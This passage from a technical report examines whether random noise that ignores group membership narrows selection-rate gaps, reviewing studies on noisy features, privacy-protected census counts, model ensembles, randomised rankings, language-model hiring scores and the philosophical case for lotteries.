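Under a strict fixed threshold, noise can widen the selection-rate gap because more members of group A than of group B score just below the threshold. Group-blind noise can also affect groups unequally if the organisation fits its model to noisy data, a manager interprets the noisy score, or a later rule rounds the result or compares it with a cutoff.

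### Unequal prediction errors

Khani and Liang, whose work Teague cites as a warning, study models fitted to noisy features. They otherwise assume favourable conditions: unlimited data, accurately recorded outcomes, and the same noise and the same link between features and outcomes in both groups. The models predict a number, such as a student's final grade, so no cutoffs are involved.

They define statistical loss discrepancy as the difference between the groups' average losses, and counterfactual loss discrepancy as the average change in a person's expected loss if that person had the same true features but belonged to the other group. The loss can be either the squared error or the residual, which is the true outcome minus the prediction and measures underestimation.

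With one feature z, suppose the true outcome is βz + α and the model receives z plus noise that averages zero. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, then gives the feature a weight of (1 − λ)β instead of β, where

λ = noise variance / (variance of z + noise variance)

If the model does not use group membership, the groups' average residuals differ by λβ times the difference between their means. The difference in squared error also depends on the groups' variances and sizes.

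In an example adapted from theirs, two-thirds of people belong to a group where z has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5. The rest belong to a group where z has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The outcome equals z, and the noise has a variance of 1, so λ is 3/11. Fitting the model to noisy data pulls predictions towards the overall average of 2, and the smaller group's mean is further from that average. The model overestimates the larger group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the smaller group by 0.55. The average squared error is 0.64 for the larger group and 0.90 for the smaller group.

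The smaller group has the higher outcomes here, so the model underestimates the more successful group. In the running example with s = 1, a model fitted to noisy scores would overestimate group B by about 0.12 and underestimate group A by the same amount. This narrows the difference in average predictions, which is an error only if the original scores were accurate.

The result changes if the model can use group membership. In the adapted example, the weight on the noisy feature falls to 0.4, and being in the higher-scoring group adds 1.8 to the prediction. Both groups' average residuals are now zero, but two people with the same true z in different groups receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average. Without noise, the model would have ignored group membership, because z fully determines the outcome. Noise therefore increases the direct effect of the protected attribute, the opposite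 of step 3 in the argument for fairness.

Khani and Liang tested these predictions on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, the final grades of 20,798 law students and the grades of 649 secondary school students. They added equal noise to every feature except group membership and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. When the model did not use group membership, noise widened the difference in squared error between communities grouped by race and between law students of different races, but not between male and female students in either student dataset. The difference in average residuals grew in every comparison except between male and female law students, whose average features were similar. When the model did use group membership, the weight it gave to membership rose with the noise wherever the groups' averages differed.

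The extra weight can also outlast the difference that caused it. If the groups become alike and the organisation adds K new batches of data, each as large as the old batch, the remaining discrepancy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. A model that doesn't use group membership has no such discrepancy once the groups are alike.

Noise can widen differences between groups when it is in the training data as well as in new cases. If the organisation fits a correct linear model to clean data and adds noise only to new cases, average residuals stay at zero in both groups and the squared error rises by the same amount in each. Teague's proposed correction adjusts the noise to each group's spread, which does not remove an effect caused by different averages.

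### Retraining on noisy features

An organisation has a reason to train its model on noisy data, since in Teague's benchmarks the neural networks trained without noise did worse when new cases contained it. It might also do so by accident, if it saves the noisy records and fits next year's model to them. In both cases, noise in one feature makes other features, including proxies, more useful for prediction.

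Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a test mark and the district where each applicant lives. Without noise, the mark predicts performance perfectly and the district adds nothing. The district has a correlation of 0.5 with the mark, because northerners do better on average. As in the bank example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, and within each district the two groups have the same marks. The employer now adds noise with standard deviation s to the standardised marks and refits the model. The general version of Khani and Liang's formula gives these weights, where ρ is the correlation:

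weight on mark = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + s²)

weight on district = ρs² / (1 − ρ² + s²)

The table assumes that the groups are equally large, that marks are normally distributed within each district, and that the employer selects the half of applicants with the highest predictions.

| Noise in marks (s) | Weight on mark | Weight on district | Selection-rate gap, old model | Selection-rate gap, refitted model |
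|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 26 points | 26 points |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 23 points | 30 points |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 18 points | 37 points |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 11 points | 51 points |

Noise narrows the gap if the employer keeps the old model, as the attenuation formula predicts, but widens it if the employer refits the model. A noisy mark is weaker evidence of skill, so the refitted model also uses the district to predict skill. With very large noise, the model would use only the district, and the gap would reach 60 points.

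The worst version at s = 1 adds noise to the training data but not to new cases, as Automunge's original configuration does. The district then has a weight of 0.29 while the marks vary less, and the gap is 49 points. If the employer instead adds equal noise to both columns, in training and in use, the refitted model makes worse predictions and the gap stays at about 26 points.

Noise of the library's default size would barely matter here, because the district's weight would be only 0.0006 even if every mark received it. But noise large enough to narrow the gap noticeably in the old model would also shift a lot of weight onto the proxy in a new one.

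### When a person interprets the score

People can respond to unreliable scores in the same way as a refitted model. The economist Edmund Phelps described this in 1972 in a theory of statistical discrimination, which explains how an employer with no prejudice might still treat groups differently. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) summarises the model. The employer receives a noisy estimate of each worker's ability and pays a wage equal to the ability it should expect, given that estimate. With normally distributed ability and noise, this is

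expected ability = m + r × (score − m)

where m is the average for the worker's group and r is the reliability of the score. The less reliable the score, the more the group average counts.

In the running example, suppose the original scores measure ability exactly and one applicant from each group scores 1. Without noise, a manager should expect both to have an ability of 1. With s = 1, the reliability is one half, so the manager should expect 0.5 from the member of A and 0.25 from the member of B. With s = 2, the estimates are 0.2 and −0.2. As s increases, the difference between the estimates approaches the half-unit difference between the groups' averages.

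Noise alone divides the standardised difference by √(1 + s²). A manager who makes the best use of both the noisy score and each person's group multiplies the original difference by √(1 + s²) instead. The table shows the effect in the earlier example of 400 places for 2,000 people.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 268 | 132 |
| Noise of s = 1, manager uses the score alone | 249 | 151 |
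| Noise of s = 1, manager also uses the group | 294 | 106 |

This can happen only if the manager knows each person's group and knows, or learns from experience, that the scores are unreliable. In the United States, Title VII forbids employers to mark people down for their race or sex in this way. But a manager who reads a name beside an unreliable score could mark someone down without recording it or even noticing. The risk disappears if software makes the final decision and has no information about the group.

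Phelps's model can also produce unequal treatment when the groups have the same average ability but one group's scores are noisier. The employer then gives less weight to that group's scores, whether high or low. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Aigner and Cain objected in 1977 that this isn't economic discrimination, because both groups earn the same on average.

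That reply does not work for selection. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 1 in B. An employer that hires everyone with an expected ability above 1 takes 13.2% of A and 7.9% of B. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* cites a general result that such an employer selects too few people from the noisier group whenever it hires fewer than half of the candidates. Equal noise does not create this problem if the groups have the same spread of ability and equally reliable original scores, but it can if their spreads differ.

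### Privacy noise in public statistics

Official statistics are a well-studied case in which equal noise has unequal results. Agencies add noise to published counts so that nobody can work out an individual's record. Differential privacy, the strictest version, guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. For a simple count, the noise typically has a scale of 1/ε, so an ε of 0.1 moves the count up or down by about 10 people on average.

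In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019) simulated government decisions based on such counts. One was where US election officials must provide ballots and other materials in Spanish. A place qualifies if enough of its voting-age citizens speak the language and have limited English, and if illiteracy among them is above the national rate. At an ε of 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over four million people, qualified in every simulation. Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, should also have qualified every time but did so in only 63% of simulations. The noise had the same distribution in both counties, but Knox was closer to the legal cutoff.

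At an ε of 0.01, a more sophisticated privacy method made the counts more accurate overall but left a few places that should have qualified with no chance of doing so. Pujol and colleagues also tried a repair that estimates the probability that a place truly qualifies and, when in doubt, includes it. At an ε of 1, the repair could raise the lowest chance of correct treatment from 54% to 80%, but the number of places that wrongly received the materials rose from 334 to 870.

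The second decision was how to divide federal grants for disadvantaged pupils, known as Title I funding, between school districts. The inequality came from rounding negative counts up to zero, since a district can't have fewer than zero pupils. Suppose noise adds or subtracts 1,000 with equal chance. A district with 10,000 eligible pupils has a noisy count of 9,000 or 11,000, which averages 10,000. A district with 100 has a count of 1,100 or −900, and rounding −900 to zero makes the average 550. Small districts therefore gain funding, and because the budget is fixed, large districts receive less.

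In the simulation for Michigan, the smallest districts received about 1% too much at an ε of 10 and about 500 times their share at an ε of 0.001. The largest districts lost 0.001% of their funding at an ε of 10 and about half of it at 0.001. The effects were weaker in Florida, which has fewer small districts. For a 95% chance that no district lost money, the government would have to increase the budget by 8% at an ε of 0.1, and to almost six times its original size at 0.001.

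Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, explain when noise has such effects. If a formula is curved, noise shifts its average result, as in the earlier example of debt and income. With a single threshold, the chance of a wrong decision ranges from almost zero far from the threshold to 50% right beside it, so two places with the same noise can have error rates that differ by up to 50 percentage points.

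Noise can also help with rounding. Pujol and colleagues simulated the division of 543 seats in India's lower house between states. A state entitled to 2.4 seats always gets two under ordinary rounding, but noise sometimes gives it three, which brings its average closer to 2.4. Over a certain range of noise, states' average seat counts came closer to their entitlements. But a state gets only one allocation, just as an applicant gets only one decision, and in any single allocation the difference between the best and worst represented states grew with the noise.

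US policy on these methods has since changed under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect in June 2026. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) explains that the order bans added noise in Census Bureau products and requires the bureau to use broader categories or withhold figures instead. In the bureau's own simulation, only 10% of the data in one employment series could be published that way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that the ban applies only to new products. Small communities will probably lose the most detail, because their figures are the easiest to link to individuals. Auditors who use census data to estimate group membership could lose some detail too.

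### Reducing variance instead

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) treat a broader range of results as a source of error, whereas advocates of prediction-time noise see it as an advantage. They study how results vary when an organisation trains the same type of model on different samples of the same data. Each finished model is deterministic, but if half of the models would accept a person and half would reject them, that person's result is in effect a coin toss.

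They measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B models produce B₁ acceptances and B₀ rejections,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, almost a quarter of the people in the COMPAS reoffending data had a self-consistency of about 0.5.

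Their remedy is to train 101 models and take a majority vote, but to give no prediction when self-consistency is below a chosen level. At their level of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. In a second version, each of the 101 is itself a majority vote of many models, which makes them agree more often. For people who still received predictions, the table shows the differences between groups in false negative rates (for incomes and mortgages) or false positive rates (for reoffending).

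| Data and groups | Average of individual models | Vote of single models | Vote of combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, men and women | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgages, Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Reoffending, white and non-white | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

Voting reduced error rates in both groups on all three data sets. In the mortgage data, voting among single models cut the false negative rate from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else. Cooper and colleagues also tested German and Taiwanese credit data and large samples from California and Texas, and found small gaps between groups in nearly every task. They conclude that much of the unfairness other researchers report on standard data sets comes from testing only a few unstable models.

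This is good evidence that variance makes decisions less accurate and more arbitrary, but weaker evidence that reducing variance narrows gaps, since the mortgage gap grew under both versions. The first column also shows what an organisation would get on average if it drew a new model at random for each applicant, and the gaps in that column are already small on two of the three data sets. So randomising between models could avoid the risk of choosing one with an unusually large gap, though it would make more errors than voting.

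Withholding predictions also makes the results look better than they are. The single-model vote gave no prediction for many people in the income data, more often for men than for women. The average model was wrong 17% of the time, but the error rate among the people left out was close to 40%. Someone still has to decide their cases. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a process without machine learning, but they did not test whether it would be fairer.

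The amount of instability depends on the models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), 78 similarly accurate scoring rules agreed completely on nearly 70% of cases. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) reports that even small collections of models identify unstable predictions much better than a single model's confidence does. Models that agree can still be wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that combining models made predictions more stable, but some errors on X-ray images remained because all the models made them.

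Combining models can also widen gaps. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, compared single neural networks with averages of ten on 15 tasks involving photographs of faces and chest X-rays. Averaging improved performance on every task. But when the networks judged whether people in one collection of photographs were 40 or older, averaging increased both accuracy and the selection-rate gap between men and women by 2.2 points. It narrowed some other gaps slightly and barely changed those in the X-ray data. The noisier single networks had smaller gaps on some tasks, as the attenuation formula would suggest, but they made more mistakes. Schweighofer and colleagues found that the group-specific adjustment of Hardt and colleagues could narrow the gaps while keeping the accuracy gained from averaging.

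## Experiments with noise that ignores group membership

Very few researchers have added noise that ignores group membership to a selection process and measured the gap between groups before and after. The closest work dates from 2020 to 2024 and consists of simulations, tests on standard data sets and some mathematical proofs. Language models have since become another source of noise, because they can score the same résumé differently each time. Researchers have only begun to compare this variation with the effect of a candidate's name.

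### Probabilities that rise with the score

Khalili and colleagues study an organisation that has a score between 0 and 1 for each applicant and a fixed number of places. They use the exponential mechanism, a method from differential privacy. With one place, person i is the winner with probability

exp(ε × rᵢ / 2) / [exp(ε × r₁ / 2) + … + exp(ε × rₙ / 2)]

where rᵢ is that person's score and n is the number of applicants. Again, a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose three people score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. With an ε of 10, their chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. With an ε of 2, they are 40%, 33% and 27%. An ε of 0 gives a pure lottery, and with a very large ε the highest scorer practically always wins. When there are several places, the method draws a whole set of people, and a set's probability rises in the same way with the sum of its members' scores.

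This is another form of group-blind noise. When there is only one place to fill, an organisation would get exactly the same probabilities by adding a random number to each score and picking the highest total, provided the numbers came from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a standard deviation of about 2.6/ε.

Khalili and colleagues prove that enough noise always reduces the equal-opportunity gap. A pure lottery has no gap, and the gap changes smoothly with ε, so it must be small when the procedure is close to a lottery. The theorem does not show that small amounts of noise reduce the gap.

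They also prove that the gap can close completely before the procedure becomes a lottery. This happens if qualified people in one group have the higher average score, but qualified people in the other group are more likely to win without noise. For example, the second group might have a slightly lower average but a much wider spread, so that it supplies most of the top scorers.

Suppose one qualified person from each group competes for a single place. The person from A always scores 0.6. The person from B scores 0.8 with a probability of 60% and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.56. Without noise, B wins 60% of the time. If the organisation adds noise with an ε of about 13, each wins half the time. If it adds more noise by lowering ε to 5, A wins 52% of the time. Heavy noise makes the average score matter more than the chance of having the top score, so as noise increases, the advantage moves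 from B to A and then disappears as the selection becomes a lottery.

Another theorem covers a less favourable case, in which qualified people in one group are increasingly over-represented as scores rise and high scores are rare among applicants in general. Noise then always narrows the gap, but only a lottery closes it.

Khalili and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores and on the US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. The simulation had ten applicants, each with a 10% chance of belonging to the smaller group, and about 39% of applicants were qualified. In the table, accuracy is the expected share of selected people who are qualified.

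| Test | Places | ε that closes the gap | Accuracy at that ε | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores | 1 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Simulated scores | 2 | 7.78 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Simulated scores | 3 | 21.11 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Simulated scores | 4 | 0 (lottery) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Credit: Asian against White and Hispanic | 1 | 10.35 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Credit: Asian against White and Hispanic | 2 | 22.47 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
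| Credit: Asian against White and Hispanic | 3 | 0 (lottery) | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Credit: Asian against White and Hispanic | 4 | 0 (lottery) | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The credit results with one or two places are the best evidence for group-blind noise. With one place, noise with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the score range removed the gap and reduced accuracy by only three percentage points. The loss was probably small because most people with good credit scores repay, so replacing the best applicant with another good one makes little difference.

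The other rows are much less encouraging. In the simulation with one place, closing the gap reduced accuracy to 0.50, when a lottery would have scored about 0.4. In the credit test with a third place, no amount of noise short of a lottery closed the gap. A separate test compared White and Black applicants, the pair with the best-known disadvantage in US lending. The gap and accuracy both shrank steadily as noise increased, but again only a lottery closed the gap. Noise worked well for a different pair of groups, whose score distributions happened to suit it.

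An organisation also can't find the right ε without group data. Khalili and colleagues assume that it knows how scores are distributed among the qualified members of each group, which requires past records of group membership and outcomes. The right ε more than doubled when the number of places rose from one to two, so a value that suits one hiring round may not suit the next. The draw itself needs no group data once ε is chosen, but an organisation that has to guess ε can overshoot, as in the example with A and B, and give the advantage to the other group.

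### Shuffling a ranking

Recruiters often want a ranked shortlist instead of a single winner. Kliachkin, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking*, propose to shuffle the ranking slightly, and say that this improves fairness without the protected attribute. They use the Mallows model, in which the probability of each possible order is proportional to

exp(−θ × d)

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates whose relative order differs from the original ranking, and a larger θ means less noise. For three candidates and a θ of 1, the probability is 49% for the original order, 18% for each of the two orders that swap one pair of neighbours, and 2% for the complete reversal.

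The same θ has a much weaker effect on a long list. With a θ of 1, about 10% of pairs change order on average in a ranking of 10 people, but only about 1% in a ranking of 100. On the longer list, the average person changes order with about one other person. Lowering θ to 0.5 raises this to about three. Noise of this size can help someone who just missed a shortlist, but it can't mix two groups that are far apart in a long ranking.

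The method can also draw several shuffled rankings and keep the best one by some criterion. Choosing the ranking that follows the original scores most closely requires no group data, but it favours the draws that changed the ranking least. The organisation does need data on group membership if it chooses the ranking by balance between groups.

Kliachkin and colleagues measure balance with an index that counts violations of proportionate fairness, which requires each group to have roughly its share of the places above every cutoff in the list. If half the candidates belong to each group, the top four should contain two from each, and the places above any other cutoff should also be split evenly, allowing for rounding.

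The first test used ten people in two equal groups and a range of starting orders, from well balanced to almost completely separated. Noise greatly reduced the number of violations in badly unbalanced rankings. It made the index somewhat worse in rankings that were already balanced, since random changes can only preserve or disturb an existing balance. A second test drew scores for five people in each group and gave one group a bonus of between 0 and 1. The results were similar, and the noise also lowered the quality of the ranking, measured by a sum of scores weighted toward the top positions.

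The test on real records used the German Credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. Kliachkin and colleagues treated the combination of age and sex as known, and housing (owned, rented or free) as the unknown attribute. They produced rankings of 10 to 100 people with a θ of 0.5 or 1, using either one shuffled ranking or the best of 15. They compared the results with three methods that deliberately balance the known groups, including one from LinkedIn. They argue that noise can give more balanced results across unrecorded attributes. They also report that as lists grew longer, the quality of the best shuffled ranking came close to that of the optimal balanced ranking. Few pairs change in long lists, which would explain much of this effect.

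This supports noise without group data less strongly than the paper's subtitle, "Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute", suggests. The shuffling started from a ranking that already used age and sex data to give each group its share of the shortlist. Also, 38% of women under 35 rented their homes, compared with 9% of men aged 35 or over, so balancing age and sex probably helped to balance housing as well.

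Kliachkin and colleagues also gave the shuffled rankings an advantage in some tests by adding random errors to the targets that the other methods were meant to meet. They ranked applicants by the amount of credit, which does not measure who deserves a loan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much good judgement an organisation would lose by shuffling a real ranking.

### Noise in the data

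Small, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is your Fair Model?*, come closest to testing the kind of noise that Automunge adds. To test whether fairness methods keep working when data become less reliable, they added noise to the inputs of trained models and measured the gaps between groups. For numerical features, they used Laplace noise with a scale of k, from 0 to 10. For categorical features, they replaced each entry with a probability of k% and drew the new value as Automunge does by default.

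The experiments used data on incomes, reoffending, bank marketing, German credit and law students, with a different type of model for each. They tested three fairness methods: one that removes correlations between the protected attribute and other features, the mixture of models from Agarwal and colleagues, and the group-specific thresholds from Hardt and colleagues. They also included an ordinary model with no fairness method, which comes closest to a direct test of noise that ignores group membership. The noise was repeated at least 100 times for each data set.

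On the income data, the strongest noise narrowed all four gaps measured in the ordinary model: selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and equalised odds. On the bank data, it narrowed all but perhaps the true positive rate gap, where the methods were almost indistinguishable. On the law school data, the ordinary model also became fairer, or at least no less fair.

Noise also widened some gaps. On the reoffending data, the true positive gap grew with noise under every method. On the German credit data, that gap was wider at every noise level than without noise for the ordinary model and two of the three fairness methods. Small amounts of noise could also widen a gap that large amounts narrowed. On the income data, some noise levels between 0 and 1 made the false positive gap wider than it was without noise, under every method.

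The group-specific thresholds were the most sensitive to noise. On the income data, their selection-rate gap grew to about 100 times its original size at a k of 1 and was still 27 times its original size at a k of 10. These ratios make the increase look larger than it is because the starting gap was close to zero. For example, a gap of 0.1 percentage points that grew 27-fold would still be only 2.7 points.

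This probably happens because the thresholds compensate for a difference in scores between the groups, and noise shrinks that difference. In the running example, thresholds of 0 for group A and −0.5 for group B select half of each group. If software replaces 10% of scores with scores drawn at random from everyone, the selection rates become 49% for A and 51% for B. If it replaces every score, the groups have the same average score but different thresholds, so the rates are 40% and 60%. An organisation that already corrects for group differences could therefore create a new gap by adding noise.

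Small and colleagues expected noise to make models fairer because it makes the groups' data more alike, as the attenuation formula implies. They treat this as a minimum standard for a reliable fairness method, but do not recommend adding noise as a way to make models fairer.

Small and colleagues deliberately set predictive performance aside, so they don't report accuracy at each noise level. They say that predictions get weaker as noise increases and that the extra errors don't fall evenly on the groups. In the law school data, for example, one group gained a significant advantage. The study therefore shows that noise in features can narrow some gaps in an ordinary model, but not whether an organisation would lose a little accuracy or most of the model's value.

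### When applicants can work on their scores

All these experiments assume that people's records stay the same whatever rule the organisation uses. In practice, people who can afford it may retake a test or pay for coaching, which can raise their score without making them better qualified. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, prove that noise can improve both accuracy and fairness when people can raise their scores in this way. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of noise, although they did not test it on data.

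Their simplest example has equal numbers of qualified people, whose feature is 2, and unqualified people, whose feature is 1. An unqualified person can pay a cost of 0.5 to appear as a 2, and acceptance is worth 1. If the organisation accepts every 2, all the unqualified people pay and are accepted, so only half of its decisions are right. Now suppose that noise gives each 1 an even chance of appearing as a 2 without paying. Paying would raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5, which does not exceed the cost. Nobody pays, and 75% of decisions are right.

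The fairness result concerns two equally qualified groups, one of which can raise its scores more easily. Suppose an organisation wants to accept people with true scores above 50. Members of A can add up to 4 points to their scores, and members of B up to 10. The best published cutoff would be 54 for A and 60 for B. If the organisation must use one cutoff, and B is five times as large as A, the most accurate choice is about 59 when scores are widely spread. Members of A then need a true score of 55 to get in, while members of B need only 49.

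Braverman and Garg prove that in their model accuracy is always lower for the smaller group, whether its members find it harder or easier to raise their scores, provided the difference in difficulty between the groups is not extreme. They call this lower accuracy a disadvantage in both cases, but it has opposite effects on applicants. If members of the smaller group can raise their scores more easily, the errors let in extra unqualified people from that group.

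If the noise is large enough, nobody finds it worthwhile to raise their score, and the difference between the groups disappears. In the example, this takes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points. An extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most 10 percentage points, which is what it costs a member of B and less than it costs a member of A. Everyone keeps their true score, so costs no longer matter and accuracy is the same in both groups. Braverman and Garg also show that for some combinations of costs, the organisation makes fewer mistakes overall with noise than without it.

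This result depends heavily on how the groups differ. In Braverman and Garg's model, the two groups are equally qualified and have the same average true score, so the problem comes entirely from unequal costs. Noise would not correct a score that underrates one group. Their proofs also use only a single feature.

An organisation that adds the noise itself may also have a reason to remove it. In the simplest example, it could promise to accept every 2 and toss a coin for every 1. Again nobody would pay. But the organisation could then see exactly who was qualified, so it would do better to break its promise and reject every 1. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule that beats the best fixed rule in their model has this weakness. They therefore prefer noise that is already in the information the organisation receives, for instance because a regulator limits what it may ask. With Automunge's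 noise, the organisation still has the exact records and can turn the noise off.

### Language models that vary from run to run

Many organisations now use prediction-time noise without having chosen it for fairness. A language model chooses each word or part of a word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so it may give the same candidate 82 points in one run and 78 in the next. If the argument for noise is right, this variation should weaken the effect of the candidate's race or sex on the score.

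The clearest measurement of the size of this noise comes from Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in a name suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, they compared the differences between names with the differences between repeated runs on the same profile.

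In four of the hiring comparisons, the names had a consistent effect of between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. At the largest effect, a candidate with the favoured name would still score higher than an otherwise identical candidate in about 59% of single runs. Names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four comparisons.

The noise therefore made individual results unpredictable without removing the consistent difference between names. If an employer averaged ten runs per candidate to get steadier scores, the difference would become easier to detect. Averaging would divide the standard deviation of the noise by about 3.2 and leave the effect of the name unchanged, so a difference of 0.31 standard deviations of the original noise would equal almost one standard deviation of the remaining noise.

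Morla and colleagues also found an error in how they had compared group differences with noise. When all the variation is random, the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two scores. An early draft of their work had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, when most of it came from this mismatch.

Noise also makes unfairness harder to detect. If run-to-run variation doubles the variance of the scores, an auditor needs twice as many candidates to measure a difference with the same precision. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested résumés with the obvious identifying details removed. Language models could still infer a good deal about candidates' ethnic backgrounds, but any common effect on suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. The paper concludes that current screening tests are too imprecise to separate such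 small effects from noise. An organisation could mistake a failure to detect an effect for evidence of fairness.

Only a few results concern the effect of changing the temperature. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) scored the same neutral résumés up to ten times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Higher temperatures made the scores vary more and could also change the average. This kind of noise therefore need not be centred on the original prediction, although the first step of the fairness argument assumes that it is. The researchers expected the extra variation to obscure differences between groups, and did not test whether it reduced them.

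*DIF* (2025) measured bias at different temperatures. The researchers asked each question three times and calculated an implicit bias score from the most common answers. The scores changed considerably with temperature, but in no clear direction across models. This is the nearest published test of whether more randomness makes a language model less biased, and it does not support the idea. But the questions were multiple-choice problems, not decisions about applicants, and taking the most common of three answers removes some of the randomness.

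Which group noise would help may depend on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared callbacks from 14 models for applicants with names typical of white and Black Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the models released from July 2024 onwards significantly favoured white-sounding names, and some favoured Black-sounding names. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so by 3.01 points, and noise that narrowed its gap would reduce the share of callbacks going to applicants with Black-sounding names.

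Language models do not choose at random between equally qualified candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models chose women more often than equally qualified men. For software engineering jobs, they also chose white applicants more often than Black ones when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone. An employer that wants to settle close cases by chance would have to run a separate lottery.

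Some of the instability in these systems isn't random. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that models that rank résumés could react as strongly to changes unrelated to a candidate's demographic group as to changes in gender or race. A candidate might lose a place because of a trivial difference in the text, and would lose it again on every identical run. This is arbitrary, but it doesn't give the candidate another chance, as prediction-time noise is supposed to do.

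### Missing measurements

Several basic measurements still seem to be missing from published work:

- how selection rates in different groups change when an organisation adds noise to a system that makes real decisions, at Automunge's default size or any other;
- how the gap and the accuracy of an ordinary model change together as noise in its features increases and the number of places stays fixed;
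- whether one level of noise can narrow gaps by race, sex and disability at the same time, starting from a ranking that nobody has already balanced;
- whether noise narrows a gap at a lower cost in accuracy than adversarially reweighted learning or another method that needs no group data;
- whether raising a language model's temperature changes the share of each group that it shortlists.

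## Lotteries: the moral case and the results

A second argument for randomness applies when several people deserve something that only one of them can have. A draw gives each of them a chance, while a ranking gives everyone but the winner nothing. This argument doesn't depend on race or sex, so measurements of selection-rate gaps neither support nor weaken it. Someone could accept that noise often fails to narrow gaps between groups and still want employers or hospitals to draw lots.

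### Claims and chances

The philosopher John Broome published the best-known version of the moral case for lotteries in "Fairness" (1990). For Broome, a person has a claim to a good if they are owed it for reasons of fairness. Need, merit and desert can all create claims. Suppose two patients have waited equally long for one kidney and are alike in every other way that matters. The hospital saves one life whichever patient it picks, but if it simply picks one, it overrides the other's claim. Broome proposes drawing lots, because the chance of a kidney partly satisfies the losing patient's claim. He calls this "surrogate satisfaction".

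Fairness in this theory is purely comparative. As *Treating Broome Fairly* points out, Broome considers it perfectly fair if people with equal claims all get the same amount, "or indeed none at all". Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair but terribly wasteful, while a lottery saves a life at some loss of fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises this part of the theory, including the idea that fairness does not itself require satisfying anyone's claim.

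Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If two equal claims call for equal chances, it would be odd for a slightly weaker claim to get no chance. So he proposes a weighted lottery, in which chances are proportional to the strength of the claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to decisions based on predictive models and set two conditions. A stronger claim must bring a better chance, which rules out an unweighted lottery, and it must not completely override a weaker one, which rules out choosing the top scorers. If three people have claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their chances of a single place are 60%, 30% and 10%. If there is a second place, the remaining two draw again with the same weights.

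Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can produce a very unfair result, since a patient who would only lose a finger without a medicine could win it over one who would die. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest claimants outright and draws lots among the next strongest for the rest. When half the places went by lot in their simulations, the average chance that a selected person would succeed fell by less than five percentage points. The partial lottery is a sensible compromise, but it again leaves people with weak claims no chance, and somebody has to set its upper and lower cutoffs.

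The argument also applies only to some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts and not against other defendants. The argument is also hard to apply to fixed thresholds. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain score may misjudge who will repay, but it has no competing claims to settle by lot.

### Does noise give people the right chances?

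Group-blind noise technically meets both conditions, since a higher score gives a better chance and Gaussian noise leaves nobody with a chance of exactly zero. But with Automunge's default noise, the applicant who was 0.1 standard deviations short of a lender's cutoff had a 1 in 78,000 chance of approval. A chance that small seems unlikely to satisfy anyone's claim, even partly.

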